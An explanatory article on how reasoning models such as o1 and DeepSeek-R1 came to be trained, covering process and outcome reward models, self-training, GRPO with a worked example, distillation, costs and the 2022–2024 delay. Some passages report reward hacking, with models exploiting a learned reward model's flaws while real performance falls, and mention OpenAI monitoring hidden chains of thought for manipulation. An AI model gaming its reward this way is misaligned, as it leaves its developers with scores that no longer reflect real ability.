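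This method solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than voting, and both did clearly worse than the process reward model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of process over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues had moved the other 4,500 problems in the MATH test set into training, so they also tried 234 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen. On these, the process reward model got 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

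The two groups' results are consistent if the number of labels matters. In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that larger amounts of process supervision did better. Their explanation is that most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so a model learns very little from being told that a solution is wrong and much more from being told where the mistake is.

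*Let's Verify Step by Step* did not use its reward model to train GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, which it called "a natural next step" outside its focus. OpenAI released o1-preview sixteen months later. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* says *Let's Verify Step by Step* is widely seen as o1's technical predecessor, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to confirm this. R1's reasoning training relied mainly on checking final answers, which is closer to STaR and to the simplest method of Uesato and colleagues.

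Later researchers have also become warier of using step scores as a training reward. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that models trained directly on these scores can exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the opportunities for gaming that a programmatic check of the answer removes. The 2021 verifier had already shown a mild version of this problem when choosing among more than 400 solutions.

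### Self-training and reinforcement fine-tuning

Labelling steps by hand was expensive, and by the end of 2023 several groups were generating the labels automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model continue a solution several times from each step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step might score 0.75. Because the score depends on whether the solution can still succeed, a mistake can score well if the model often recovers from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can be less reliable than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

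The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers were already using to train chatbots on human preferences. Mistral-7B's score rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the reward model to choose among several solutions raised the scores to 89.1% and 43.5%. *Self-Explore* (2024) lists three other papers from early 2024 that derived step labels in much the same way.

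Singh and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept to final answers and simplified the procedure further. The project grew out of experiments on Minerva, in which some of the same researchers had noticed that MATH solutions written by the model made good training data. Their method, ReST-EM, works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of MATH's training problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems in APPS.
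2. A program marks them, and the researchers keep at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
3. They fine-tune the original model on these and start again with the result.

Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models. The large version gained 6.3 points on MATH over three rounds, reaching 41.9% and implying a starting score of about 35.6%. The small version gained 5.9 points. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points, but most came in the first round, and a second round made the results worse. They attributed this to overfitting, because the score on the training problems kept rising. Even with a single solution per problem, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, possibly because its own were closer to what it would normally write.

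Before ReST-EM, rejection sampling fine-tuning had used a single such round on GSM8K, with gains that shrank as the models got larger. Singh and colleagues found that gains grew with model size on their harder problems. They worked in rounds because ordinary reinforcement learning generates new solutions after every update, which takes a lot of computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

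*ReFT* (2024) used ordinary reinforcement learning. The model first trains briefly on human solutions. It then writes many solutions to the same problems and is trained with PPO, which rewards the correct ones. In one experiment on GSM8K with CodeLlama, a model specialised in code, accuracy dropped just after the switch to PPO and took about eight passes over the data to recover. By the thirtieth pass, the PPO versions were still improving, while fine-tuning on human solutions had stopped producing gains. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) highlights that ReFT's gains required no extra training data.

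These methods remained in use after o1. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, sorts reinforcement fine-tuning into four families by the resources they need. Methods like PPO need the most, methods like STaR need the least, and methods like GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, fall in between.

### What was public by the end of 2022

| Part of the later recipe | Public by | Work |
|---|---|---|
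| Many attempts per problem, marked by a program | October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues |
| Training on the model's own right answers, in rounds | March 2022 | Zelikman and colleagues |
| A starting model trained on large amounts of mathematical text | June 2022 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| The same training on a 70-billion-parameter model, with only five human solutions | November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues |

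*Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* dates the academic prototypes of this training to 2023, but Zelikman and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues had already built prototypes in 2022. The maths experiments mainly lacked long chains of reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues limited solutions to 400 tokens, and Lewkowycz and colleagues to 512. STaR's chains usually had as many calculation steps as the human solutions, and otherwise tended to have fewer. Nobody was yet training models to go back over their work at length. The maths experiments also mostly discarded wrong attempts, whereas *CodeRL* had already given failing programs negative scores in July 2022.

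Learning from right answers brought modest gains. It added 7.6 points on GSM8K for GPT-J and 17.9 for DeepMind's model, and a year later ReST-EM added about 6 points on MATH. Minerva's extra training text had added almost 25 points on MATH without any rewards. In late 2022, a laboratory had good reason to spend its computing budget on better text and larger models first.

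## How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on a maths exam where the company's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved about 9%, a large jump after the modest gains of 2022. OpenAI published the scores but little of its method. DeepSeek published both its scores and its method when it released R1 four months later, so most of what outsiders know about training a reasoning model comes from R1.

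### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's announcement describes the training in a few sentences and otherwise mostly reports results. A large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and the company calls the process "highly data-efficient". OpenAI chose the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for the strongest American high school students, as a math test because recent models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that those tests no longer separated them.

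| Method of choosing the answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Vote over 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 samples, ranked by a learned scoring function | not given | not given | 93% |

The learned scoring function sounds like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it works. With it and a thousand attempts per problem, o1 scored 13.9 out of 15, which puts it among the top 500 students in the country. The announcement's headline figures are for o1 at its highest compute setting, not for the weaker o1-preview available that day.

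Choosing among many attempts also mattered in programming. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. It would have scored 156 on average if it had picked its submissions at random from the same attempts.

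Two graphs plot o1's AIME accuracy with a single sample, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used in answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute by some factor. OpenAI gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate that factor. The second graph had the more obvious commercial use, because a company could get better answers from a finished model by paying for more tokens.

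OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the chains for signs that a model was manipulating users, which meant leaving them unaltered rather than training the model to make them presentable. It did not want to show these unfiltered chains to customers, and it also cited competitive advantage. In the announcement, OpenAI did not describe the reward, the training problems, the model's size or the base model.

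### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because people tend to leave their checks and second thoughts out of written solutions, and its researchers suspected that imitating such solutions would limit what the model could discover.

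A base model doesn't necessarily answer questions, so R1-Zero needed a template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it, first thinking through the reasoning and then giving the answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. The question follows, and the model continues from where the assistant's reply begins. The template contains no advice on how to reason.

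*DeepSeek-R1* describes two rewards, which count equally:

- **Accuracy.** The final answer matches the reference, or the program passes its tests.
- **Format.** The model puts its reasoning between the right tags.

DeepSeek used no reward models in this training to score answers or reasoning steps. Its researchers had found that models learn to exploit a reward model's flaws during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of compute.

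In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes over its data, which implies a pool of about 208,000 questions. That is more than twice the 88,000 reasoning problems it lists for R1, so R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, its accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest.

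The responses also grew longer throughout training, although no reward depended on length. Training strengthens any habit that leads to more right answers, including checking work, which takes more tokens. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry" in the model's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

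Some of the late rise in "wait" may come from a higher token limit, though DeepSeek presents the behavior as having emerged by itself. At step 8,200, around when the rise occurred, the researchers doubled the maximum length of each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped.

The base model may also have contributed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, acknowledges that the web pages in the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a lot of maths and code. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes some of the time, and this text may have taught the base model to check its work occasionally.

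To test this, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model released in August 2024, before there was any o1 output to copy. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. So a model can improve this way without having seen o1's answers, although this one ended far below R1-Zero. DeepSeek's attempts with two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. Their responses became longer and repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

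### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The company had introduced this algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), where it used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

A correct answer is more informative on a problem the model usually fails than on one it nearly always solves, so training needs an estimate of how well the model would normally do. PPO, the older algorithm, gets this estimate from a value model, a second network of about the same size that learns to predict the reward from a partial response. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average reward.

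The advantage of attempt *i* measures how much better it did than the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

*J*(θ) = E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ ) ]

with

ρᵢ = π(*o*ᵢ | *q*) / π₀(*o*ᵢ | *q*)

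*D*ᵢ = πᵣ(*o*ᵢ | *q*) / π(*o*ᵢ | *q*) − log( πᵣ(*o*ᵢ | *q*) / π(*o*ᵢ | *q*) ) − 1

The symbols mean the following:

- *q* is a question, *o*ᵢ is the *i*th attempt at it, and *G* is the number of attempts, 16 for R1. E is the average over questions and groups of attempts.
- π(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the probability that the model in training gives to that attempt. π₀ is the model as it was when it wrote the attempts, and πᵣ is a reference model, an earlier copy.
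- ρᵢ is how much more probable the attempt has become since the model wrote it. It starts at 1.
- The clip function leaves ρᵢ alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise returns the nearer end of the range.
- *D*ᵢ is a penalty, known as the KL penalty, for moving away from the reference model. It is 0 when the two models agree on an attempt and positive when they don't. β is its weight, 0.001 for R1.

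Here is an invented group of five attempts at the question "What is the last digit of 7⁴?" All five use the right format, so the format reward adds the same amount to each. The table leaves this reward out because it doesn't affect the advantages.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7² = 49, and 49 × 49 = 2,401 | 1 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 8 | 0 | −0.82 |
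| 3 | The last digits go 7, 9, 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | 49 × 49 = 2,407 | 7 | 0 | −0.82 |

Two of the five attempts are right, so *m* = 0.4. The squared distances from 0.4 are 0.36 for the right attempts and 0.16 for the wrong ones. They average 0.24, and the square root gives *s* = 0.49. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = 1.22 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether it calculates the standard deviation by dividing by 5, as here, or by 4, which would give 1.10 and −0.73.

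Training now makes attempts 1 and 4 more probable and the others less probable. Attempt 4 gets as much credit as attempt 1, although its method is nonsense. Attempt 3 used a good method but stopped one digit too early, and it gets as much blame as attempt 2. These errors should average out over millions of attempts, because attempt 4's method of adding the numbers will usually give a wrong last digit.

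Dividing by *s* gives the most weight to whichever outcome is rare. With groups of sixteen, the advantages are:

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A group with all right or all wrong attempts teaches the model nothing.

The clip function limits how far one group can push the model. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of attempt 1 by 10% increases its term in the sum from 1.22 to 1.35. Beyond 20% the term stays at 1.47, so raising the probability further adds nothing. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which is a very loose limit. It lets the probability rise to eleven times its earlier value, and the lower limit, −9, never applies because ρᵢ can't be negative. The researchers found that a tighter limit stopped the model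 from learning on many tokens, while too loose a limit could make training unstable.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse with its usual default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore saving the memory and computation that a value model needs. A value model is also hard to train on long chains of thought, because it must predict the reward from a partial solution that the language model may later retract. Since PPO dates from 2017, the wait for GRPO probably explains little of the time between idea and product.

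### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a chain. It also followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek turned it into a product in four stages:

1. **Starter examples.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and the researchers kept the readable ones with right answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these.
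2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This worked as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. That reward kept the languages apart but lowered coding scores slightly.
3. **Filtering and retraining.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions per problem. The researchers kept the correct ones and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks. They then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000.
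4. **Final reinforcement learning.** The model trained for 1,700 more steps on reasoning and general requests together. Programs marked the reasoning, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage discards the second stage's parameters. R1 learns that stage's reasoning only from text the second-stage model wrote, so this step is distillation between models of the same size.

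| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

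On maths, R1 ended only two points above R1-Zero, and on science it ended below. Training on the starter examples lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, which stages 2 and 3 recovered. The main gains from the four stages were readability, better programming and much better handling of ordinary requests.

DeepSeek says it used the starter examples mainly for product reasons, because users like reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". The researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it mostly reflects their own choices. R1's chatty asides may not be good evidence of how it thinks, because annotators wrote the examples they are based on.

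The helpfulness reward models caused the trouble DeepSeek had feared. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 steps of stage 4.

R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA, compared with 79.2% and 75.7% for o1. R1's training text may have included discussions of older contests, although DeepSeek had removed about six million maths texts that overlapped with test questions. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after training. R1 scored 75% on it, and o1 scored 80%.

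DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot, V3, comes from the same base model as R1 and scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes R1's improvement over V3 to reinforcement learning, since many of the innovations in the model's design were older.

Longer chains explain part of the gain, but an ordinary model can't match it by spending as many tokens on separate attempts. On 366 problems from 2024 maths competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote over sixteen of its answers, which used more tokens in total than R1, barely helped because separate attempts can't correct each other's mistakes. R1 also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, writing fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Graves's 2016 networks needed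 a special halting unit to make this kind of adjustment.

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller public models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It used no reinforcement learning on them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not given | 9.3% | 32.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 16.9% |
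| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 | 50.4% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 | 70.0% | 57.5% |

The smallest model has about a four-hundredth of R1's parameters and still scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, a maths competition. However, it solved only half as many programming problems as GPT-4o.

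For comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6%. For a small model, copying a stronger model's written reasoning therefore worked better than discovering the reasoning by trial and error, and it took far less computation. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's chains of thought, which OpenAI hid from competitors for o1 and DeepSeek made available to everyone by releasing R1.

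### What the $294,000 covers

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the cost of training based on Nvidia H800 chip hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Item | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero accounts for most of the total because it ran for about 198 hours on 512 chips, while R1 took about 80 hours. The largest omission is the base model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million that the company had already spent. The table also omits the failed runs on small models, the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, the distilled models and the staff. It prices the chips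 as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. The $294,000 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final runs for someone who already has the base model and knows exactly what to do, but it excludes the cost of working out the method.

### Kimi k1.5

On 22 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek's paper appeared as a preprint, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, posted *Kimi k1.5* (2025). It reports a score of 77.5% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 74.4% OpenAI had announced for o1.

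Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded right final answers, did without a value model and compared each attempt with the average of its group. But it didn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. In the example with five attempts, a right answer would get +0.6 and a wrong one −0.4, and a rare outcome would get less extra weight than under GRPO. Moonshot also used a penalty to keep the model close to its state at the start of each round, a technique called mirror descent.

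Moonshot made other choices that DeepSeek did not:

- It fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 but not for R1-Zero.
- It added a length reward that favours shorter responses among the right ones and penalises long wrong ones. DeepSeek let R1-Zero's responses grow.
- It started with easier problems and more often picked the ones that the model was failing.

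Two companies got similar results with different training details, which suggests that the details matter less than the large base model and the checked answers. But the two projects aren't fully independent evidence, because both papers came four months after OpenAI announced that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, which is useful to know before committing hundreds of chips to it.

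### What researchers changed afterwards

Researchers soon dropped parts of R1's recipe. *Reasoning Curriculum*, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave out the KL penalty, the first two to encourage exploration. DeepSeek had already weakened the penalty by replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* also rewards only correctness, dropping the format reward, which can discourage exploration.

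*Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. DAPO also sets separate lower and upper clipping limits, and *AgentMath* adopts a higher upper limit so that the model learns more from unlikely tokens that matter for complex reasoning.

DAPO also gives long responses more weight than GRPO does. GRPO, as papers usually write it, averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group. If a group has one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, each response counts for half, so a token in the short response has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens instead, so all 1,000 count equally.

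Researchers still disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, another variant, leaves the division out, as Moonshot did. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents all three algorithms as different ways of treating the standard deviation.

DeepSeek conceded that R1 overthinks simple questions. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much longer a model's responses become on problems it already solves, without a matching gain in accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened these responses by 19.0% on single questions and 31.4% on multi-turn tasks. Their method continues reinforcement learning on unsolved problems, but on solved ones it trains the model to stay close to a running average of its recent versions. With this method, the changes in length were −3.7%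 and 13.7%, and accuracy was as good or better.

R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, and later research has extended the training to models that do. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents on tasks with more than 75 rounds of tool use. It found that running the usual method for longer was inefficient, because an untrained model wastes compute on long attempts. So it starts with distillation and gradually lengthens the tasks.

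These research papers show what is common in published work, but they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers may have made the same changes or quite different ones.

The main uncertainty about o1's training is what OpenAI rewarded. Rewarding correct final answers was enough for R1 to reach o1's scores, but OpenAI could also have scored the intermediate steps. It already had the step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and it used a learned scoring function to rank o1's answers. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the two models share a base. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training cost either, and R1's is a poor substitute because DeepSeek was repeating a result it knew to be possible, while OpenAI had to pay for the experiments that established it.

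## What the idea was waiting for between 2022 and 2024

By November 2022, Uesato and colleagues had trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. OpenAI released o1-preview 22 months later. The gap could be due to weak base models, the cost of training, the trial and error needed to find a recipe, researchers' preference for other projects, or a company that had the method working and kept it secret. More than one of these could be true, since each may have caused delay at a different time.

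### Stronger base models

If base models were the obstacle, the same reinforcement learning should improve strong base models much more than weak ones. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They used GRPO with the same settings and about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded only correct answers. However, they matched the difficulty of the problems to the model and gave some weaker models simpler prompts. The table shows six of the ten models. The average covers six sets of maths problems, and the AIME score is the mean of 32 runs.

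| Base model | Average before | Average after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1, 7 billion parameters | 5.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.6% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 11.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 27.6% | 49.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 40.3% | 55.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
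| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 45.9% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

All ten models improved, by 9 to 22 points on average. Their starting averages were up to 41 points apart, so a model's final score depended mostly on where it started. On AIME, the contest where o1 had done well, the three weakest models stayed below 1%. The oldest model, Mistral v0.1 from 2023, went from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, but its long responses turned into gibberish in a mixture of languages.

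Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied what makes some models better starting points for reinforcement learning. They gave two models with 3 billion parameters the same training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen 2.5 reached about 60% and Llama 3.2 only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and drop approaches that weren't working. Llama seldom did either, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen.

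They then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these habits, and after the same reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the habits. Examples padded with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%. A laboratory in 2022 might therefore have supplied the missing habits, if anyone had known which ones mattered. But Countdown is a narrow puzzle that needs little mathematical knowledge, and Llama 3.2 is a 2024 model, probably much better than anything of its size in 2022.

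Some of the advantage of 2024 base models over earlier ones may have come from training on the output of chatbots, which was much scarcer in 2022. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen 2.5's early habit of checking its work to the large amount of synthetic text in its training data, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the training data for R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Mistral Small is some evidence that such text isn't essential, since the share of its responses that checked or backtracked rose from almost nothing to about half during training. But it is a 2025 model, and its training data may also include text written by other models.

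Google arguably had a good enough model for a first success by June 2022. Minerva's largest version solved 33.6% of MATH problems with a single answer. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, the training by Zeng and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Math from 19.4% to 39.6% and Mistral Small from 43.6% to 70.6%, so Minerva's score falls between the two models' starting scores. The comparison is rough because the two groups prompted their models differently. A large gain on MATH looks feasible in 2022, but a result like o1's on AIME does not, since DeepSeek-Math scored only 0.6% on AIME after the training.

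OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 months before o1-preview, so weak base models explain little of OpenAI's wait after that. They explain much more of DeepSeek's wait, because DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model as R1, only about a month before R1. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote at the time that several companies could make reasoning models "as long as they're starting from a strong pretrained model". Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* discusses his post.

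### The cost of sampling and training

DeepSeek reported that the final training runs for R1 cost $294,000, not counting the base model. A large laboratory could have afforded them in 2022 even at ten times that price.

The number of attempts wasn't prohibitive either. The simplest method that Uesato and colleagues tried in 2022 took roughly 3.6 million solutions over its five rounds, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. The big difference is in length. At 400 tokens each, the limit that Cobbe and colleagues had set for GSM8K, the 2022 solutions would total about 1.4 billion tokens. Assuming R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total about 27 billion, nearly twenty times as many. That was a lot of speculative computation for a method that had been adding a few points.

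A smaller trial would have cost much less. In one run by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math's average score more than tripled within 80 training steps, while its responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200. The gain came quickly because the starting model was good for its size, so a laboratory in 2022 would have needed a larger, more expensive model to get the same result.

The published figures mostly leave out the cost of finding the method. Second Thoughts cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that developing R1 from V3 cost in the low millions of dollars, possibly as much as $10 million, and gives a guess of hundreds of millions for OpenAI's spending on o1. Neither number comes from a company's accounts. The essay has a better-supported figure for o1's successor, o3, which by its arithmetic cost about $1.5 million to run on a single benchmark of 500 puzzles in its most expensive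 mode, five times as much as R1's final runs. Money therefore limited how many experiments a laboratory could run and at what scale, but it didn't rule out a first demonstration.

### Finding the recipe

Soon after the model's release, Sequoia Capital interviewed three of the o1 researchers in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that o1 drew on years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out". Lightman, the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, said that his group had built several special-purpose systems for maths before one run of the eventual method beat them all. He saw that model get stuck in its chains of thought, write that something was wrong and backtrack to look for another path. He had doubted that he would ever see this in a model that only predicts one token after another.

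According to Brown, the team had been discussing how to build in backtracking and self-correction, and then decided to let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline". Those abilities then appeared almost on their own. Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking why they didn't just let the model think for longer, and that it improved each time they did.

This makes the short solutions of 2021 and 2022 look more important. A model can gain little from a second attempt under a limit of 400 or 512 tokens, so the experiments of that period could hardly have shown the effect that convinced the o1 team.

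Other sensible choices also do damage. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding a strict answer format held back models that were poor at following instructions, and that training failed when the problems were too hard for the model. They also tested the usual practice before R1, which *ReFT* had followed, of fine-tuning on conventional worked solutions first. This raised scores quickly, but the model then explored less during reinforcement learning and ended up worse.

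Dan Hendrycks, who led the paper that introduced MATH, mentions tree search of the kind that had worked for Go as a larger detour. In a post that Second Thoughts reproduces, he says that copying o1 is much easier for a group that knows which dead ends to avoid, and that OpenAI's proof that the approach worked "did most of the heavy lifting". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that it is relatively easy to copy something known to work, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

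The speed of the copying partly supports them. The essay's author guesses that DeepSeek didn't start on R1 in earnest until OpenAI announced o1, which would leave at most four months to build it. Hendrycks disagrees in part, because DeepSeek's papers from earlier in 2024, including *DeepSeekMath* in February, show that it was already pursuing reinforcement learning for reasoning.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that the final recipe resembles the simplest method that Uesato and colleagues tried in 2022, so nobody had to invent a complicated algorithm. Researchers spent the time finding out that the simple method kept improving with long answers and large runs, and then making such runs work. Lightman says that academics who join OpenAI are often surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems. Brown points out that going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also took years, though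 the idea of adding data and chips was clear from the start.

### Researchers with other priorities

Reinforcement learning with neural networks was popular between about 2015 and 2019, when programs learned to play Atari games and Go. Brown says in the Sequoia Capital interview that GPT-3 then succeeded without much of it, and many researchers switched to other work or lost faith. Akkaya had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, which she expected to be the way forward.

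Some of this was reasonable, since better training text had raised maths scores far more than rewards had. Companies also had chatbots to build after the end of 2022. Second Thoughts lists images, voice, web search and agents among the projects that occupied the large American laboratories while DeepSeek concentrated on fewer.

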